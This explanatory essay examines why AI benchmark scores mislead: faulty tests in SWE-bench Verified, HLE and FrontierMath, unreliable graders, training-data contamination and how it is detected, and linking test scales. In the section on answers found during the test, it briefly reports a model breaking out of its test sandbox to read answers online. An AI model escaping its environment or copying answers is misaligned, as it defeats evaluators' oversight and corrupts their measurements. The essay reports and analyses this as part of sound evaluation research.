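OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Many faults got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks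 (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests require details that a correct repair doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check things that the description doesn't mention. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three because the original developers fixed all three at once. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

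The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, far less than the 59.4% that people might remember, which is their share of the audited tasks. The true share of the whole set could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those reliably, so few of them can have tests that reject correct repairs. Any faulty tests among them are more likely to accept incorrect repairs.

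If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which OpenAI describes as a slowdown. That rise closed only a quarter of the gap to 100%, but more than two-thirds of the gap to 83.6%, which shrank from 8.7 points to 2.7.

That calculation assumes that models fail all the faulty tasks, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model that scores 80.9% has solved 97% of the sound tasks if it passed none of the faulty ones, but 89% if it passed 31 of them.

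GPT-5.2's reasoning on one of these tasks suggests how it managed this. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model recalled that Django, the web software the task uses, had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and guessed that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A task with an unfair test can therefore help detect whether a model has seen the solution, because a model that has seen it is much more likely to pass.

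OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more systematically. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw memorised details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Claude quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word, and Gemini reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much of them, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

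OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement at real software work, and stopped reporting them. Its evidence doesn't quite establish that conclusion. The experiment shows the models had seen some solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks were affected, or how much of the six-point rise came from memory. The case against using the benchmark to rank the best models is much stronger, since 82 faulty tasks are more than enough to obscure a lead of one or two points.

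OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the probing checked for leaked solutions, so it doesn't show whether SWE-bench Pro's tests are fairer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's makers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key will nearly always pass that filter. If 5% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and the models could solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter would raise the share of wrong keys to 21%. Human reviewers then had to find them. HLE's makers say that each question got one to three reviews in the first round, and that organisers or trained experts approved the final selection in a second.

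*HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough check of the result. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and worked solution, while several models each attempted every question eight times. The team's own experts then approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. Two independent groups proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and the team's experts chose or combined these to produce 1,143 repaired questions. They couldn't settle the remaining 689.

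These numbers don't mean that only 27% of HLE was usable. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The table shows how the other repairs affected scores on the questions without images. "Repaired questions" are those where the question or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
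|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The scores also indicate how many questions had faults that mattered. Since the other questions didn't change, a model's gain on the whole set divided by its gain on the repaired questions should equal the share of questions repaired. For five of the seven models with published results, this ratio is 26%. So Zhai and colleagues changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the set.

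The errors lowered every model's score but didn't change the order of the models. That supports the defenders' view that even a flawed fixed test can rank models, at least when they are several points apart.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret. Grok scores about 24% on the questions that weren't repaired and 43% on the repaired ones, while Gemini scores about 48% and 49%. The repaired questions are much easier for Grok, the weaker model, probably because models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs. A wrong key is easiest to notice when several models agree on a different answer, and correcting it gives all of them a point. Wrong keys on questions that no model can solve are harder to find. Even if all the corrections are right, the repaired questions are probably not typical of HLE's faulty ones.

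The experts' own judgments are also open to dispute. One question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having another model draft text for it to accept or reject. Test-takers must give the share of the draft that the main model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because chips round numbers differently when drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly all of it, which is right in theory, though an engineer might well prefer the original.

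A wrong answer key also makes models look overconfident, because it counts confident correct answers as confident mistakes. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

The audit also helps explain why HLE scores with tools have stayed in the mid-60s. Even the best models in the table matched the original key on only a fifth of the questions that later needed repair. If a perfect solver did no better on those, the original test's ceiling would be about 79%. If half of the 689 unsettled questions are just as faulty, the ceiling falls to about 68%, not far above the best reported score of 65.0%. This rough estimate suggests that even a perfect solver would miss many of the points that models still miss on HLE.

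### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's makers wrote their own problems and had experts vet them, but still underestimated their error rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. By June the human review was finished, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

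Epoch AI had used the earlier estimate to calculate how many problems were beyond current models. Models had together solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. If a third of the problems had fatal errors and all of these were among the unsolved 43%, test errors would explain most of the apparent limit of AI's mathematical ability, and only about 10% of the problems would be sound but unsolved.

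### Faulty graders

Ballon and colleagues found that a grader can distort benchmark scores as much as a wrong answer key. They first had a mathematician read every Omni-MATH problem twice. The mathematician edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for a grader that compares only final answers. The tagged problems included 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that involve an image and 54 that ask for an estimate.

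They then had two automatic graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge is a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained for the job. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. They set aside 14 where the problem or its reference answer was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it couldn't determine whether two expressions were equal. In one case it failed to recognise a simplified fraction.

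The 96.4% applies only to disagreements. It implies that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both graders got wrong. Omni-Judge's errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so GPT-5's overall score hardly changed. But on the hardest quarter of the problems, the choice of grader changed another model's score by 12 points, and switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

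Both graders mishandled broken problems. For 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was true because the figures were missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem was to find the smallest positive integer not used anywhere in a particular 2023 contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 got it right, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

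### What repairs cost

Correcting only the answer key is a minor change under Terminal-Bench's scheme, because evaluators can re-grade older models' answers. Correcting a question makes earlier scores incomparable with later ones until the older models answer it again, and some of those models may no longer be available.

Adding a constant to the old scores doesn't work either. Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on both versions of HLE, and the gain ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

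HLE's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 64% on it without tools. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 57.2% on the original HLE with tools. Removing tools wouldn't raise the score, so the new set must be easier, have a more accurate answer key, or both. Artificial Analysis had also used only HLE's text questions, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images, and a model that can't process images is still graded on all of them.

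The new set is more informative about where the two models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 68% to 64%, and the whole lead comes from the knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. Both models score 78% on reasoning.

An easier repair is to delete the faulty questions. Without its 82 faulty tasks, SWE-bench Verified would have 418, and anyone with task-by-task results could recalculate every old score without running a model again. The deleted tasks are still worth keeping, because a model that passes them has probably seen the answers.

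## Contamination experiments: how much leaked questions raise scores

A model trained on some of a test's answers may have gained few or no points from them. It might have answered those questions correctly anyway, or the answers may have appeared only once, early in training, and had no lasting effect. To measure the gain, researchers either write a new version of the test that no model can have been trained on, or deliberately add test questions to a model's training data and see how its score changes.

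### Four routes to a higher score

Test questions and their answers can get into the training text word for word because developers train on text from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. It cites an audit that found contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2, a 2023 model. Training text can also contain paraphrases of test questions, which are harder to find. Contamination can also come from training a model on many other tasks in the test's format, such as multiple-choice questions. A model with web access can find the answers during the test.

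Training on the test questions breaks the rules of machine learning, but it is cheating only if the developer does it deliberately. Copying the answer key during a test is also cheating, unlike looking up facts with a search tool the evaluator provided. Practising the test's format is ordinary preparation, like a student working through past papers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

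Paraphrased test questions are harder to classify. A reworded version of an unusual puzzle leaks that puzzle, but a common programming exercise is something any programmer should learn, even if it resembles a test question.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a model would score 60% without help, and it has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions. If those questions are typical, it would have got 60% of them right anyway, so the leak adds at most 4 points. In general, a model that would honestly score s and has memorised a share L of the answers will score

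s + L(1 − s)

The gain can be larger if the leaked questions are harder than average. It would be 10 points if the model would otherwise have failed all of them.

A leak of constant size distorts the level of the scores more than the trend. If two models would score 60% and 80% without the leak, and both have memorised the answers to the same 10% of questions, they score 64% and 82%. The scores are 4 and 2 points too high, but the measured improvement is 18 points instead of 20. A constant leak therefore makes progress look slightly slower than it is. Progress looks too fast only if later models have seen more of the answers. If the first model had seen none, the measured improvement would be 22 points.

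For leaks alone to explain the rise on GPQA Diamond from 39% to 95%, a model no better than GPT-4 would, by this formula, need to have memorised 92% of the questions.

### Fresh copies of old tests

Researchers can check for leaked questions by writing a new test in the same way as an old one and comparing each model's scores on the two, since models can't have memorised the new answers. If every model's score falls by a similar amount, the new questions may just be harder, and the old test still ranks the models correctly. Leaked questions probably raised a model's score on the old test if its score falls much further than those of other models.

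The best-known example comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the models had become specialised to those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new set of 10,000 images, called ImageNet V2. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and had crowd workers check them using the original instructions.

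Every model scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When models were given five guesses per image, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the fall. AlexNet, an early model, lost 12.5 points, and the best model lost 10.7. In logits the losses are about 0.5 and 0.6, which is roughly what we'd expect if the new images were harder by a fixed amount. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they collected. So a lower score on a fresh copy of a benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model was overfitted to the original.

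Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care to match the difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had human writers produce 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The writers had no help from language models. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of five, succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.

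Some models still scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points. These included nearly all the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests. Even the models that scored lower could do arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

The leading models may have trained on leaked questions despite their good result. The best ones scored over 95% on GSM8K, and if a model can score 95% without having seen the questions, memorising the entire test adds at most five points. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that strong models had seen some of the questions but could solve them without remembering the answers. They point to Mistral Large, the only Mistral model unaffected, because it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one model.

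#### Recent models

The newest comparisons also find lower scores on altered tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its 5.5-point lead is only about one standard error on 89 tasks, so this is weak evidence that the order holds.

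It's also unclear why the scores fell. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects the tasks are based on. The models are therefore less likely to have read the solutions on the web. The models may have trained on very similar tasks, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. A timed human trial like the one for GSM1k would help settle this.

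*BenchChecker* (2026) examines bug-fixing benchmarks and attributes much larger losses to contamination. The top ten entries lose up to 11.8% of their score on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on the harder Multi-SWE-bench. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average loss is about 20% for easy tasks and 40% for medium ones. *BenchChecker* infers that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder.

Removing the effect of the same leak lowers scores by a larger proportion on a harder test. If 10% of the answers have leaked, a model that would score 60% without the leak gets 64%, and losing the extra 4 points lowers its score by 6%. A model that would score 20% without the leak gets 28%, and losing the extra 8 points lowers its score by 29%.

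*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions lowered scores but largely preserved the models' ranking, a result more like ImageNet's.

### Planting leaks on purpose

Researchers who test a model on a fresh copy of a benchmark have to infer what the model saw in training. They can instead train a model themselves and add a known number of copies of each test question to the training text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, using questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. The table shows the accuracy of models of different sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

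| Parameters | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Larger models gained more from a few copies of each question. By the formula above, seeing each question four times raised the smallest model's score as much as memorising 10% of the answers would, and the largest model's score as much as memorising 32%.

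These models trained for a fairly short time, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is the "Chinchilla" guideline for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. Many developers train for much longer, and the effect of a leak then fades. In the smallest model, 12 copies of a question added 18 points at twice the guideline but had no detectable effect at 15 times the guideline. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training, the model eventually lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times.

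They found the same fading in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data. Four copies of the test questions raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After only 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the gain grows with the number of copies and can fade with further training.

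So a few copies of a test in a huge collection of web text may not matter much. This is less reassuring for frontier models because they are far larger than the models in these experiments, and larger models memorize more from each copy. Leaks on the web are also likely to be scattered throughout the training text, and Bordt and colleagues found that models retain questions best when the questions recur throughout training.

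#### When the model has to write out a solution

Bordt and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, which requires a model to write a solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters with as many as 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems.

Including up to ten copies of the test in the training text made almost no difference to scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped. The test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Making the models choose words more randomly also removed most of the gain, especially on long solutions, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing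 the rest of a memorised text.

These models were too small to do any mathematics, so they could only repeat solutions they had memorized. A model that can already solve some of the problems might learn a method from a leaked solution and use it on other problems.

#### Leaks late in training

Developers usually finish training a model with a shorter stage called fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set of examples. The effect of a leak at this stage has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples with no leak.

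A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%. Large-scale training on clean data therefore raised the average more than the leak did, but the leak took much less training. The version trained on leaked questions also scored higher than the third version on GPQA Diamond.

### Paraphrases in the training text

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that would teach a model to solve a test question despite different wording. They searched all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the text used in earlier training. They found matches for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For example, one MBPP exercise is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat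 list, and the training data included another program that does this.

They then used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, to test how such examples affect scores. They wrote variants of half of the 250 problems and mixed them into the fine-tuning data of three models. The models' scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning, although the models had seen no variants of those problems. A developer could therefore remove every leaked question from a test and still get an inflated score on the rest.

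The share of matching examples in this experiment may be higher than it sounds. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples match any given test question. They applied this rate to all 125 MuSR problems at once, so the variants made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. But they found no natural matches for MuSR in Olmo's data, and story problems are surely rarer on the web than basic Python exercises. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean version's score fell late in training.

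To find out whether the models had become better at reasoning or only at MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on more variants and tested it on another set of mystery stories. Its score didn't improve, but it was close to chance, so a small improvement might not have shown up. Training on MBPP variants, however, also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the training improved programming ability and not just the MBPP score.

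### Giving every model the same preparation

A new version of a test in the same format can't show whether a model trained on that format, because a model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions will do well on both versions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same practice before the test.

Researchers compared 56 models of up to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. On GSM8K, the models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

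Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the newer models' advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no clear lead in that format. They pulled ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, as in MMLU, because they had got better at answering multiple-choice questions.

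After all models received equal preparation, the gain since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of training compute fell to about a sixth of its original size. This finding concerns efficiency rather than the frontier, since models trained with more compute still scored higher.

Preparing models equally also makes different benchmarks rank them more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

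Many tests have no suitable practice set. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, instead let a model practise on the test questions without their answers, apart from one solved example. The model answers each question several times, and the training rewards answers that agree with the majority. To check that the model wasn't only adapting to those particular questions, they trained models on half of a mathematics test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

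They applied the method to a small mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. Once all the models had been prepared equally, the gap nearly vanished, although one version, trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept a lead. Differences in the test harness may also explain some of the original 27 points, because the published scores came from separate papers.

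Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy works well for a company that plans to fine-tune a model and wants to know how good it will be afterwards, but someone who will use a model as it comes cares about its score without extra practice. Evaluators also usually can't prepare the closed models at the frontier this way, because they can't retrain them.

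### Answers found during the test

A model with a search tool can find a benchmark's questions online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity. The search results may only mention the benchmark, a page may contain the question or material about it, or a page may give both the question and the correct answer. In the last case, the test measures only whether the model can copy the answer. Contamination can also occur in tests that don't allow web access. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a model got out of its test environment and read the answers online.

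This kind of leak can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. It can also grow as more people post the questions, so the same model might score higher a year later. Unlike answers memorized in training, though, copied answers leave traces in the transcript, so evaluators can discount them, as Anthropic did for HLE.

### How evaluators detect leaks

Developers can search their training data for long passages that match a test question. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for 13 matching words in a row. This works for exact copies, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that no standard filter caught more than 6.5% of the paraphrases they had identified. Searching this way can also raise false alarms, because a reading-test passage taken from a website will match even if the questions and answers never leaked.

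Some developers now check for similar meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-copies and similar content. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing suspect questions changed most of that model's scores by less than 2.5 points. Such results depend on how well the search detects leaked questions, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the training data.

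Another method is to measure the probability a model assigns to a test's exact wording. Zhang, Da and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K's wording a higher probability tended to lose more points on GSM1k. The relationship was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, and ordinary, formulaic text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so a high probability doesn't prove that a particular model trained on the test. The method can also detect leaks too small to affect scores much. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, a single copy of MATH in the training data made its solutions much more predictable but barely changed the scores.

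In a completion test, a model has to fill in a withheld part of a question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess missing answer options. They guessed correctly less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks, but still got some of the new ones right, probably because the options followed a pattern.

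#### Test questions recited by base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter completion test. It gives a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, one test question and lets it keep writing after it answers. A leak counts only if the model then writes another test question exactly, with its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a 2026 model from Baidu, recited 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA's main set this way. In one HumanEval problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

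To estimate how much the models gained, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every recited question as wrong and recalculates the average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Marking recited questions wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last and, on GSM8K, lowers its score from 91% to 17%. This method assumes that ERNIE couldn't have solved any of those questions without the leak, so the drop doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that leaks don't change the order of models. ERNIE scored about 86% on the questions it didn't recite, but that figure may be too high because it could have seen those questions without reciting them. Its score without leaks is somewhere between 17% and roughly 86%,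 a range too wide to determine its real rank.

Even this strict test can wrongly indicate a leak. All four models appeared to reproduce 13 to 14% of WinoGrande from memory, but this benchmark is made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model given one sentence can often infer the other. The test can also miss leaks, because a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

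For agents, evaluators can check whether a model knows rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When asked to list its instructions for tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. One task was to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and the model listed the ranges that the hidden tests required for the four voices. Any harmony textbook gives typical ranges, so the model could have guessed those. In the original audit, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they had changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

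### What the remedies cost

One way to limit contamination is to keep the test questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions that aren't in the test. However, outsiders can't check secret questions or repeat the results, which is a serious drawback given the error rates that auditors found in HLE and FrontierMath. The questions also don't stay completely secret, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. And developers can still train models on the test's format, which may be one reason that Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets had no measurable effect on saturation.

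The GSM1k problems were kept private at first, with a promise to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if open models reached 95%. Outsiders could then check the old results, but the test would no longer be safe from leaks.

Evaluators can also use only questions that appeared after a model's training data ended. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that some models score much lower on programming problems from after that date. But there may be few such problems, and with only 50 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, larger than the 4-point effect of the leak in the example above. The questions also differ between models, so this method loses the main advantage of a fixed benchmark.

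AI Engineer (2026) reports that DeepSWE's makers commissioned all 113 tasks from scratch instead of adapting repairs from existing projects. This avoids reusing solutions that are already public, but it protects the scores of the first models tested better than those of later ones, since developers can prepare for the benchmark once it's known.

Evaluators could also keep running a fixed test, to continue the series of scores, and occasionally write a matched set to check how far those scores have drifted from what models can do on new questions. They would need to run some older models on both sets to tell whether a gap comes from leaked questions or from a harder new set. Good matched sets take a lot of work, though. GSM1k, which covers only school arithmetic, started with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,205.

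## Linked scales: comparing models across developers and years

Replacing a test that is no longer useful ends its series of scores. GPT-4o got 50% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-6 Astra got 64% on HLE-Diamond, but we can't tell from these scores how far apart the models are without knowing how much harder the second test is. People who run school tests have had this problem for decades, and they address it by linking the tests.

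### The 1986 reading test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. In 1986 its reading scores fell by an implausible amount. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director called the result "a real mystery" and that officials delayed the report by at least four months.

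Most of an expert panel blamed the apparent decline in 1986 scores on changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the pupils really had got worse (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). To find out, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions in 1988. The new analysis left only a slight decline, which the analysts couldn't fully explain, and scores had recovered by 1988. The 1986 pupils had answered questions from 1984, but in a different order and alongside different questions, and Zwick (1992) gives this as part of the cause.

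The statistician Albert Beaton usually gets credit for the rule that came out of this episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The rule appears in the report *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), and *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) quotes it.

An AI benchmark's measure includes the testing conditions as well as the questions. If the prompt, the tools or the time limit changes, the scores will change even when the questions stay the same.

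NAEP then split into two tests. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main test follows changes in what schools teach, while the long-term test keeps the same booklets and procedures. The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the programme, says the two tests' trend lines "do not quite match up" over the years they share.

The difficulty of a question can change over time even if its wording doesn't. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. Contamination has a similar effect on an AI benchmark, since the questions stay the same while the models' training data changes.

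### Two ways to link tests

Examiners can link two tests by putting some of the same questions in both. Suppose last year's class got 60% on the shared questions and this year's gets 70%. This year's class is better, and the examiners can use the size of the gap to work out how hard the new questions are.

The other way is to give both tests to the same people, or each test to a random half of one group. If the average score is 80% on one test and 50% on the other, the second test is harder, and the examiners can allow for that when they compare other people's results.

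Two AI benchmarks rarely share questions, so evaluators link them through models tested on both. In one respect this works better with models than with pupils, because a saved model doesn't learn between tests. Evaluators can run a 2023 model on a 2026 test if the developer has kept the model available, but they can't give a new reading test to the 9-year-olds of 1986, who have grown up.

### How Epoch AI's scale works

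Ho and colleagues give each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha). The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The slope corresponds to a question's discrimination.

A small example shows how this can compare two models that never took the same test.

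| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | – | 73% |

We can set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and assume for now that both slopes are 1. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. The middle model's 88% puts it 2 units above the easy test, at 2. Its 27% on the hard test puts it 1 unit below that test, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% puts it 1 unit above the hard test, at 4.

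The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for the old model on the hard test and 98% for the new one on the easy test. An evaluator who can still run the models can check both predictions.

The estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's capability would be 3, so the same four scores would give a gap of 3 units instead of 4. To choose between these answers, the evaluator needs scores from another model on both tests. A model that gets 95% on the easy test has a capability of about 3, and it should score 50% on the hard test if the slope is 1 but 73% if the slope is 2.

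The comparison also depends on the middle model. If it had memorised some answers to the easy test and would have scored 82% instead of 88% without them, its capability should be 1.5. Correcting it would also lower the new model's estimate by half a unit, though the new model itself had not changed. Such errors matter less when many models have taken both tests, unless most of them were trained on the same leaked answers.

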